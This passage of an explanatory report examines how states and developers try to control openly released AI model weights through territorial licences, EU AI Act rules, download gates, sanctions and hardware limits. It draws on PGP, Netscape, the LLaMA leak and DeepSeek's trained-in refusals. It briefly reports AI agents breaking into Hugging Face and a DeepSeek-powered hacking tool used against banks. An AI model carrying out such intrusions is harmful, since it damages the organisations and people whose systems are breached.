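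If the Canadian licence instead excludes only companies based in the EU, the Singapore company can sell its app in Spain without breaking the licence. The developer remains the provider because it has not excluded the model's use in products for the European market.

The case is harder when a licence excludes the EU but people there can still download the model. The guidelines don't require an address check, so the licence alone might be enough. But the developer would find it difficult to call the exclusion unequivocal if its own page served thousands of downloads to users in Spain. A block would make the developer's intention clearer, even if people could get round it.

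The guidelines do not directly address mirrors. If a hobbyist reposts the Canadian weights where Spaniards can get them, the hobbyist did not develop the model and may not be acting commercially, as the Act's definition requires. Since the developer excluded the EU market, there may be no provider until a company builds the weights into a product.

A court might not accept the Commission's solution even for the Singapore company. The guidelines will guide enforcement but are not legally binding, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed. The Singapore company did neither, so it could argue that the Commission has stretched the definition.

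A developer that excludes a territory may also lose the Act's exemption for free and open-source models. Providers of these models need not prepare technical documentation or appoint a European representative, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone interested obtain it. The European Commission allows developers to verify users for safety or security, but not to discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

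A developer that serves Europe but blocks visitors from China could therefore lose the exemption, though it might argue that discrimination required by another country's law is not unfair. The Singapore company could not claim the exemption either, because the Canadian licence is not free and open-source, so it would have to document how someone else trained and tested the model.

### Licences that exclude a territory

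Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of open-weight models released in 2025. For the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, it states that rights are "not being granted to you if you are an individual domiciled in" the EU or a company with its principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to people who only use a product that contains one of these models. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

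The restriction depends on where the user is based, not on their current location. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that an American company may have developers in its Paris office work with the models. An employee who lives in France may use them for that company's work but not for a private project. An IP address check would therefore often be wrong, blocking a licensed New Yorker who is visiting Paris and admitting an unlicensed Parisian who is visiting New York.

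Meta also says that companies based outside the EU may sell products in the EU that contain the models. This resembles the licence in the second Canadian example, so the clause probably does not make anyone else the provider under the Commission's guidelines. Meta wrote the clause before the guidelines appeared, and may have wanted only to avoid licensing European developers directly.

The Chinese company Tencent has instead limited model licences by territory. The licence for its Hunyuan 3D 2.0 model (Tencent, 2025) states that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". The company used the same words for Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025. On a natural reading, a designer from Seoul may use the model while working in Tokyo but not after returning home.

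Both companies have since released models without such limits. Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, a language model from April 2026, still had the company's own community licence. For the full version in July, Tencent (2026) switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, and said that developers worldwide could download it. VentureBeat reported in *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* that the change removed the preview's geographical limits. A user in the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback on the model's download page, *Hy3*.

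Meta followed on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model also licensed under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta released it in Europe even though the Commission had gained the power to impose fines eight days earlier. The open-source exemption may have encouraged this, since a licence that excluded Europeans would not have qualified.

Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. That model's licence would show whether Meta is dropping territorial terms generally or only for a model small enough to run on a laptop. Meta's older models remain under their existing licences.

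A territorial licence gives a government very little control. If a start-up in Lyon builds an app on Llama 4's multimodal weights, Meta may be able to sue the start-up, but French officials cannot enforce Meta's licence. Meta can also choose not to sue, or change its terms for the next model, as it did in August.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Meta's case against the Lyon start-up would be strongest if copyright protected the weights, because copying them without permission would then be unlawful even if the start-up had never agreed to any terms. No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. The Commission's guidelines describe open-source licensing as a form of licensing that "makes use of copyright", which presupposes that a model contains something to protect but does not establish it.

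The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that copyright does not protect an ordinary alphabetical phone directory, however much work went into it. A work needs some human creativity. Under *Feist*, the enormous sums developers spend on training therefore do not count. Developers could argue that they were creative in choosing the training data and the model's design, but a computer then calculated the weights, and nobody could have predicted any one of them.

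Rozenshtein and others use much the same fact to argue that weights are not speech. Speech and copyright have different legal tests, so weights could be speech without being copyrightable, or the reverse. But a developer who argues in one case that the weights express its engineers' ideas will find it awkward to argue in another that a machine produced them.

European law would probably govern what the start-up did in Lyon, and it too grants copyright only to an author's own intellectual creation. A separate EU right protects investment in databases, but each item in a database must mean something on its own, and a single weight usually means nothing without the others.

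Copyright does protect ordinary code that people write to load and run a model, but this is of limited help to a licensor because other people's software can often run the same weights.

### Copies from a mirror

If copyright does not protect the weights, the licence can still work as a contract. Meta can sue a person who clicks "I agree" on its site and then breaks the terms, but someone who downloads the file from a mirror may not have agreed to them.

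In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced an on-screen licence as a contract, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the material. Matthew Zeidenberg had bought phone listings on a CD and put them online, against the licence's terms. The court added that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the CD in the street. A person who finds weights on a mirror, with no licence attached, is in much the same position.

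Companies try to close this gap in two ways. Tencent states in its Hunyuan 3D licence that anyone who uses or copies any part of the model has accepted the terms. That may work against people who have read the licence, but a company can't usually bind strangers by declaring that they have agreed. Meta requires anyone who redistributes Llama models to include the licence. If the operator of a mirror does so, later users have notice of the terms, and a court is more likely to find that they accepted them by using the file. If the operator leaves the licence out, the operator breaks a promise to Meta, but people who download from that mirror still haven't agreed to the terms.

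A territorial licence is therefore fairly secure against people who download from the publisher, but whether it can be enforced against people who use mirrors depends mostly on the unsettled question of copyright.

### When the publisher knows that files are leaking

Publishers usually know that some visitors lie about where they are. American export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a publisher cannot avoid knowledge just by ignoring the evidence. But a publisher can know that some visitors are lying without knowing that a particular visitor is.

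Suppose the Ohio company screens for foreign governments, and its support desk receives an email from a Brazilian ministry asking for help installing the program. An official evidently downloaded it from a private account. The company's precautions probably still excuse that download. If the company then sends the ministry an update without a licence, it is knowingly supplying a government. If it receives fifty such emails and keeps the same checks, it will struggle to show that those checks are adequate.

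The Bureau of Export Administration's January 2000 rule was more lenient toward people who posted encryption source code openly. Open posting did not show that a publisher knew of a forbidden export, and the publisher did not have to make inquiries. A publisher who screened visitors could therefore learn something incriminating about one of them that an open publisher had no reason to look for.

Under the European guidelines, a developer's clear exclusion of the market counts even if it fails to keep the model out. The Canadian developer would not become the provider merely by reading in a newspaper that the tutoring app was on sale in Spain. If it then accepted a share of the Spanish revenue, it could hardly claim to have clearly excluded the market. Similarly, under a licence, an owner's knowledge that an excluded customer is using the model does not by itself give that customer permission,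 but an owner who openly helps the customer for years may lose the right to complain.

In general, a publisher does not become responsible for a mirror just by knowing that it exists, but it could by promoting it. A developer that blocked German visitors but posted a link to a mirror for them would have much the same problem as Corley had with his links to DeCSS.

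## What does a geo-restricted download achieve in practice?

A geo-restricted download can protect its publisher legally even if the file leaks, as it usually does. Copies of strong American encryption programs, and later of Meta's first LLaMA model, reached people outside the approved group within days or months. But many businesses bought or built an alternative instead of using an illicit copy, so the restrictions still affected who used the files.

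### MIT's PGP site

On 24 May 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released version 2.6 of PGP, the email encryption program. Zimmermann (1994), in *Zimmermann statement on PGP 2.6*, said that MIT was using the kind of controlled site that other distributors of encryption software had already used to prevent exports. MIT offered the program only to American citizens in the United States and Canadian citizens in Canada.

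The checks on PGP downloads relied mostly on users' honesty. According to *Where to get PGP (correction on PGP 2.6ui)* (1994), users had to agree to two licences and answer some questions before the site gave them the name of a temporary directory that held the files. Because the name changed, a shared link would soon stop working, but users could still share the program itself.

On 8 June, 15 days after MIT released PGP 2.6, Shostack (1994) reported in *your mail* that a site in Italy had it. The message went to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers and activists who promoted encryption. Some of the files on the Italian site may have been 2.6ui, an unofficial version that people outside the United States had built from older code, so MIT's version may have taken longer to arrive.

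Firmer evidence comes from August 1994, when *PC Answers*, a British magazine, put PGP 2.6 on its cover disk with the MIT licence. Winter (1994), who reported this on 21 August, thought it was the plain MIT version and remarked that if it was not supposed to leave the United States, it had "leaked in a big way". The restricted program had apparently reached British magazine buyers within three months of its release.

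### Netscape's strong-encryption browser

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, had much more to lose than a university did. It produced a version with 128-bit keys for the United States and Canada and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that total. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit Netscape key by trying possible values, which took about eight days on some 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

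At first Americans could get the strong version only by buying it. Officials worried that foreigners, possibly including terrorists, would download it if Netscape put it online, according to Tech Monitor, and the company negotiated with the State Department for months before getting permission. Americans could download it by 15 July 1996.

Netscape's checks were stricter than MIT's. In *Netscape download requirements*, Weinstein (1996) told the Cypherpunks that the company had agreed to collect each user's name, address, email address and telephone number, and to keep these details in case the police needed them. A notice on the page warned users that false answers broke the export regulations. Anyone who did not want to give their details could still buy the program in a shop.

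The server also checked the answers against one another. When Peter Junger, the law professor who sued over the encryption rules that year, mistakenly entered New York's area code with his Cleveland address, the server told him he had made an error. Junger described this, and Green (1996) replied in *address verification databases* that the American version was already on the usual foreign download sites. The check had stopped Junger, at least until he corrected the mistake, while foreigners could apparently get the program without answering any questions.

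Green didn't say who posted the foreign copies or when. They may not have come from Netscape's site, since an American could have bought the program earlier and sent it abroad. The leak therefore shows that people got around the export restriction, but not that the online checks failed. A book from the publisher Packt also reports that people mirrored the 128-bit browser in Europe.

Sternlight (1996), in *US versions of Netscape now available*, expected copies to leak but not to reach the mass market abroad, and wrote that the safeguards were meant for "the mass of overseas users, not the odd clever hacker". The 1994 cover disk is some evidence against this expectation, because it brought a leaked program to a magazine's ordinary readers. But Netscape did try to keep the strong version out of its own foreign channels. Asked what would happen if outsiders uploaded it to the company's official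 mirrors abroad, Paquin (1996), in *US versions of Netscape now available*, replied that Netscape reported known distribution errors to the State Department and cleaned them up, and that everyone involved had cooperated so far.

The best evidence for Sternlight's view comes from Netscape's complaints to Congress. Katz (1996), in *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz*, said that Deutsche Telekom had wanted Netscape's 128-bit software for a German health network in which patients would carry their records on smart cards. Netscape could not sell it, so a German company was going to build the software from scratch. Deutsche Bank turned to another German firm, Brokat, which added stronger encryption to Netscape's export version. Even if strong copies were already on European servers, free to download, a bank or telephone company is unlikely to run its business on an illicit program that the manufacturer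 will not support.

Katz estimated that the controls would cost Netscape at least 40 million dollars in European sales that year. Netscape was lobbying to end the controls, so it had reason to estimate high. Even so, the examples suggest that the restriction kept an American product from lawful foreign buyers without keeping strong encryption from them. Thawte, a South African company, advertised that its web server offered 128-bit encryption everywhere because American rules did not apply to it.

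Microsoft told visitors in *Beef Up Your Security with Our 128-bit Version* that the site would check whether their computers were registered in the United States or Canada. Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers run download sites in many countries, instead kept its encryption software only on sites outside the United States, so that Americans could import it without anyone having to export it from the country.

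Netscape's American-only download lasted about three and a half years and ended after the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported that the company was offering the 128-bit version worldwide in 23 languages.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta was more selective with its first LLaMA models than Netscape had been with its browser. When it announced them on 24 February 2023, it invited researchers to apply for the weights. It approved applicants case by case, and its licence forbade commercial use. Meta screened applicants by who they were rather than where they lived, but its screening was at least as hard to pass as a country check.

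On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to a copy of the weights on the web forum 4chan. Meta had copies and links removed from some sites but could not get back the files people had already downloaded. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which let people run the smaller models on a laptop. This made a leaked copy much more useful to anyone without a data centre.

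Many people still followed Meta's terms. A team led by researchers at Berkeley trained a chatbot called Vicuna from LLaMA and at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Users had to add these differences to Meta's weights to reconstruct the chatbot, so the team did not have to redistribute Meta's weights itself. In April the company Together and several research groups began rebuilding LLaMA's training data from public sources, so that developers could train similar models and use them commercially. They would have had little reason to spend money on this if every company had been willing to use the leaked file.

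When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version. Some of these came before the first version's weights leaked, and Meta did not approve them all. But for most of the five months between the two releases, applicants could have found the weights elsewhere without asking Meta.

### The arithmetic of leaks

A developer can vet people carefully and still expect a leak. Suppose it approves 5,000 people, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reposting the weights. The chance that a particular person does not repost them is 0.999. If the recipients act independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times:

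1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 1 − 0.0067 = 0.993

If each of 5,000 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reposting the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 99.3 per cent, even though 4,995 of them would be expected to keep it to themselves. With 100 recipients, the chance falls to 9.5 per cent. To get the risk below 5 per cent with 5,000 recipients, the developer would have to find people who each had no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reposting the file, and no application form can measure honesty that precisely.

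The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Colleagues in a laboratory share storage, security rules and opinions about openness, so they may tend to leak or not leak together. If the 5,000 people worked in 500 laboratories of ten, and each laboratory had a single 0.1 per cent chance of leaking, the overall chance of a leak would fall to 39 per cent. But 0.1 per cent is only an average. If one of the 5,000 applied in order to leak the weights, the overall chance is 100 per cent whatever the others do.

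The 99.3 per cent figure also does not show when the first leak would happen. If the 0.1 per cent chance is spread evenly over a year, the first leak has a 50 per cent chance of happening within about seven weeks. LLaMA leaked after one week. A seven-week delay could help a company that needs time to fix a security flaw before attackers can use the model, but it would be of little use to a government that wants to keep a model from a rival army for ten years.

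The calculation also does not measure how many people use a leaked copy. A file that three people find on an obscure forum counts the same as one that a magazine gives to all its readers. The calculation leaves out companies such as Deutsche Telekom that do not want an illicit copy.

### Country gates on Hugging Face

Netscape's form has a close modern equivalent. On Hugging Face, developers can "gate" a model, so that users must log in and request access before downloading it. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. For its Llama models, Meta has asked for a name, date of birth, country and employer, and has recorded the location suggested by the user's IP address.

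Hugging Face also lets developers close a gated model to visitors who appear to be in the European Union. Meta used this setting for the Llama 3.2 vision models, which it released on 25 September 2024 under a licence with an EU exclusion like Llama 4's.

Other accounts on Hugging Face soon posted copies of the vision models without the country check. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, converted copies appeared within days. Many of the people who post such copies do so to offer formats that run faster or need less memory, not to help Europeans, but anyone can download the results.

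Nobody seems to have published a count of Europeans who downloaded these copies. Hugging Face shows the number of downloads for each page but not the users' countries, so public figures don't show whether the gate greatly reduced European use or hardly changed it. European companies with legal departments had good reason to avoid the copies, since they had much more to fear than an individual student did.

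### How often licence terms survive

Someone who downloads a copy may not learn that the original licence excluded their country. Several studies have measured how well licence terms survive as people adapt models and build them into software, but none has measured territorial terms.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models descended from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face. It found that licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards more permissive ones, often violating the original licence.

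Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied which applications use published models. They collected records of 1.6 million models up to April 2025 and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that used any of the 9,112 most popular. They checked that the code ran the model, to exclude programs that only mentioned it in a comment. This left 136,375 code repositories using 6,999 different models.

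In 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links between a model and an application where both licences could be identified, the application's licence appeared to conflict with the model's. The most common conflict, found in 109,214 links, was between a model's special machine-learning licence, which often restricts how people may use the model, and an application's permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Only 0.4 per cent of applications built on models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that kind.

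These rates depend heavily on the definition of a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1 per cent and 3.2 per cent. They argue that the older rules miss terms specific to AI licences, such as the common requirement to pass on the original conditions. Jewitt and colleagues also relied on the licence labels developers chose, some of which are wrong.

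Even the 35.5 per cent probably overstates the problem for territorial control. The researchers found applications by searching for a model's Hugging Face name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base". A program containing such a name usually fetches the weights from the publisher's own page when someone runs it. Even if the programmer left out the licence terms, a user in an excluded country would still have to get past the publisher's gate. The drift that Laufer and colleagues found between models is more worrying, because people who publish an adapted model often upload a complete new set of weights.

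Original publishers are careless with licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 items that major organisations on Hugging Face had released under three kinds of permissive licence. Only seven (1.5 per cent) included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Meta's 133 items included the licence text. Omitting the text does little harm when the licence is standard, since anyone can look up the Apache terms. But a company's own licence may exclude South Korea in one version and not in the next, and a user who never sees the text cannot guess this.

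Publishers also have few ways to find out who is breaking their terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking" and notes that the origin of a model or its output is hard to trace. If a company in an excluded country runs a model on its own servers and tells nobody, the developer will probably never know.

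### FREAK and Logjam

The weakened export versions of American encryption software were still causing trouble in 2015.

An American online shop that wanted foreign customers had to support the weaker "export-grade" encryption used by their browsers. Its web server therefore offered both strong and export-grade encryption, and each connection used one or the other, selected at the start. After the US government relaxed its export rules in 2000, servers no longer needed the weak option, but many operators never switched it off.

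On 3 March 2015, researchers from the French institute Inria, Microsoft and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker on the same network as a victim could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. If the server still supported this, it sent back a 512-bit key of the kind the old rules had allowed. A bug made several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accept the weak key although they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours on rented computers, for roughly 100 dollars, and impersonate the website.

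A University of Michigan team scanned the web and found that 36.7 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the export-grade keys, as did 9.6 per cent of the million most popular websites. The National Security Agency had wanted encryption abroad to be weak, and the discoverers demonstrated the attack on the agency's own public website.

That May, a second group, which included some of the same researchers, disclosed Logjam, an attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It exploited a flaw in the design of the connection itself, so browsers without the FREAK bug were vulnerable too. The researchers found that 8.4 per cent of the top million sites were affected. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. After a week of preparatory work on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

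The export rules were one of several causes. Without them there would have been no export-grade option to leave on, but operators had fifteen years to switch it off, and browser makers should have found the FREAK bug. A restriction meant to weaken foreigners' encryption also exposed Americans, because both groups used the same servers.

### National rules that travel with the weights

Model weights can carry one country's rules to another even when nobody intends it. China requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models accordingly. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or the status of Taiwan, R1 often refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position.

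DeepSeek trained refusals into R1's weights, so anyone who downloaded the model got them too. DeepSeek's app also had a filter that could delete an answer after the model had written it, but that filter stayed on the company's servers.

People abroad could also train the refusals out, and DeepSeek's licence allowed them to. Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a retrained version, R1 1776, on 18 February, 29 days after the original release. With experts' help, the company listed about 300 subjects that Chinese models avoid, gathered some 40,000 questions about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on factual answers. In Perplexity's own tests on more than 1,000 examples, the retrained model almost never gave evasive answers, and its mathematical and reasoning scores barely changed.

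The refusals had not entirely gone, at least from a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that this version answered freely at full precision. But some answers in line with the Chinese government's position returned in a compressed copy, with its weights rounded to save memory. People often compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware, so a user could get a model its publisher had tested and still receive answers the publisher thought it had removed.

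Chinese regulators therefore cannot make foreigners keep the behaviour they require at home, but foreigners who use a model without retraining it will usually get that behaviour anyway. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese models were the basis for 63 per cent of the new derivative models published on Hugging Face in September 2025. Some of these will go on avoiding questions about Tiananmen Square in countries where no law requires it, unless their developers retrain them as Perplexity did.

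## What can a state still control after weights are public?

A state that can no longer stop people from copying a very large model may still have some power over who runs it, because most users depend on a few companies for the hardware. Kimi K3 would fill about a million floppy disks, and almost nobody owns a machine that can run it at a useful speed, whereas PGP fitted on one disk and ran on any home computer. The state has far less power over who runs smaller models.

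### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at a precision of four bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The real files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes. The format adds a one-byte scaling factor to every 32 weights, which explains nearly 90 gigabytes of the difference. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes.

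K3 takes three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, about 21 minutes on a ten-gigabit line, and about 35 hours on a 100-megabit home connection.

Running the model is harder, because the chips need the weights in very fast memory. K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts. According to Moonshot AI, the model selects 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so only 104 billion parameters are active for each one. This saves much computation, but the next token may need different experts, so the server has to keep all of them loaded.

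The easiest way to run K3 is on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used program for serving models. Figures from Spheron (2026), a company that rents out computing power, show how little room there is on older chips:

| Nvidia chips | Fast memory | Room for K3's 1,561 GB | Rent per hour, November 2026 |
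|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB to spare | $53.92 |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | 25 GB short | Cannot load the model |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB to spare | $70.40 |

These setups are close to the minimum. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, which suits a company with many users. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimated that 64 chips cost about 17 million yuan (well over 2 million dollars) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply.

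Renting eight B300 chips is much cheaper than buying them. It costs about 1,300 dollars a day at Spheron's price, which a criminal gang could easily afford. The hardware requirement therefore keeps K3 from determined users only if the companies that rent out chips check what their customers do.

A patient user can also manage with less memory, because software can leave most of a model on disk and fetch the experts it needs for each token. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a project that ran a model of about K3's size in 25 gigabytes of ordinary memory, though slowly. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which take up 52 gigabytes at half a byte each. A disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need over seven seconds to fetch them, so an answer of 750 words, or roughly 1,000 tokens, would take about two hours. K3 also writes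 out its reasoning before it answers, which could add many more hours.

### How soon smaller models catch up

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

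The gap is narrower when open models of any size are counted. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, 93 days behind.

Small models are still improving. On 20 November the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's results, in which Inkling 2 Mini beats Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at coding. The two models are about the same size, so the results do not show that a laptop can now do what K3 does.

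If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds, control over data-centre hardware delays the spread of a new capability to home computers by six months to a year, or perhaps longer. Scale will still matter after that. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out tens of thousands of actions, according to Uren, and one laptop could not run such a swarm nearly as fast.

### What Washington considered in July 2026

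Shortly before Moonshot released K3's weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The administration was also considering the order on hosting liability.

American companies that used the models objected. Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026) describes a letter of 22 July in which the Little Tech Association and 179 start-ups warned that a complete ban would put many of them out of business, since nearly half of the start-up products in a survey relied directly on Chinese open weights. Nvidia's letter came two days later and had 133 signatories by 28 July, and Lawfare later counted more than 230.

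Uren had thought the government would almost certainly put some Chinese developers on the Entity List. According to Zhou, it had not listed any over distillation by mid-October. The letters may have helped prevent this, but so may diplomacy, since President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). The recommendations are not law, and the main new restriction in force by early December was on chips.

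### Sites that host or run the models

A company can host a model by storing its files for people to download, as Hugging Face does, or by running it on its own machines and selling the answers, as firms such as Together AI do. An order that made both kinds of company liable would affect the second kind of service more, because most customers could not run K3 themselves if the service disappeared.

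American hosts would probably comply quickly with an order because they have assets to lose and know which models they offer. The same order would not bind ModelScope, a Chinese platform that Moonshot's page links to. Services that run the model are also spread across countries. Nebius, a company based in Amsterdam, supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release, and Huawei announced that its Ascend chips could run it, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026).

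American hosts would also have trouble recognising what they had to remove. A site can spot an exact copy from its hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash. As the House Homeland Security Committee warns, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin. Hugging Face has tens of thousands of conversions of Qwen models alone, so it would have to rely largely on what uploaders said about their files. The order could reduce accidental use of Chinese models, but people could still deliberately hide a model's origin.

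The US government has removed foreign software from the market before. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software and, starting that September, from updating it. Antivirus software soon becomes nearly useless without updates, so the ban also affected existing users. Downloaded weights need no updates, so a similar ban would have little effect on people who already had them.

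### Cloud companies that rent out machines

Cloud companies may not know which models their customers run. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, lets customers upload K3's weights and then runs the model for them. A rule against offering Chinese models might not cover this service. A rule against running them would, but CoreWeave would have to examine customers' files to comply.

Screening might be feasible for K3, because few customers upload 1.56 terabytes of weights and then request eight B300 chips. A careful customer could disguise the model, though this would take some effort. Screening would achieve little for a model the size of Inkling 2 Mini, since the customer could run it at home.

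A state could also require cloud companies to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule never took effect. It would have been of limited use for controlling published models, because running one takes no training.

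### Businesses and government contractors

Large companies are the easiest users to regulate. The House investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley reports that they used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Companies like these have auditors and lawyers, so they would be unlikely to keep using a banned model in secret.

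They may not know they are using one, however. Suppose an airline buys a chatbot from a supplier that built it on another company's model, and that model is a fine-tuned, renamed version of Qwen. The House report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product, so that each buyer can see what earlier sellers used. This would work well among honest companies. An intermediary that left Qwen off the list would be hard to catch, though it would be committing a kind of fraud that courts already punish.

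Procurement rules bind fewer organisations but are legally simpler, because a government can choose what it buys. They can also affect private customers. If a company sells the same program to the Army and to banks, removing a Chinese model from it altogether may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. A contractor that gets only a small part of its business from government might instead keep the model and stop bidding for those contracts.

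A ban on business use also hampers security work. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An exemption for security work could preserve this use, but only if a company could rely on it during an attack without asking for permission.

A ban on business use would not affect most attackers, as Amodei pointed out. The House report describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models companies such as Airbnb may install would not have protected those banks.

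### What the Entity List does to a developer

An Entity List designation does little to restrict published weights, as Zhipu's case shows. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025, but Zhipu kept releasing models that anyone could download. The House report notes that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 despite the listing.

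Listing Moonshot would have much the same limits. Moonshot would find it harder to obtain chips and other American technology, which could slow its future work, and some cautious companies might avoid its models even though using them would still be legal. Whether a listing would punish the right conduct depends on how much distillation contributed to K3. Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could account for K3's performance, although OpenAI had good reason to complain about distillation.

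### Sanctions and informational materials

Treasury sanctions would go further. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, Americans could generally not pay the company, sign contracts with it or deal in its property. A firm in Texas would have to stop buying access to Moonshot's API. It is much less clear that a student in Texas who downloaded the weights for free from a mirror would be breaking the law.

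Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using it to stop Americans from importing or exporting books, films and other "informational materials". In 1994 Congress extended this exemption to every format and means of transmission. The statute's examples include compact discs and news wire feeds, but not software or anything resembling weights.

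The Treasury reads the exemption as covering finished works but not works made to order. Published weights are finished, so an American who downloads them can at least argue that the exemption applies. A company that pays Moonshot to adapt a model probably cannot, and neither can one that buys answers through the API, since the model generates those only after the customer asks.

The student's argument also requires a court to accept that weights are information. It helps that the exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission," so a file can qualify even if only a computer can read it. The government would answer that people download weights to run a machine, as critics of First Amendment protection for weights also argue. A judge could accept that argument under the First Amendment and still reject it here, because Congress may exempt more than the Constitution protects.

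The closest precedent is the Commerce Department's 2020 attempt to use IEEPA to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from American app stores. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban because it would at least indirectly stop Americans from exchanging informational materials. An executive order against hosting Chinese weights would face the same objection if it relied on IEEPA. However, the TikTok judges were protecting people's videos and messages, which are much more obviously informational than a file of numbers.

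This exemption does not bind Congress, which can pass a new law. In 2024 it passed one requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, assuming that the First Amendment applied and holding that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Congress could probably restrict Chinese weights with less legal risk than a president acting alone, but it would still need evidence of the danger.

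### *Van Loon* and code that nobody controls

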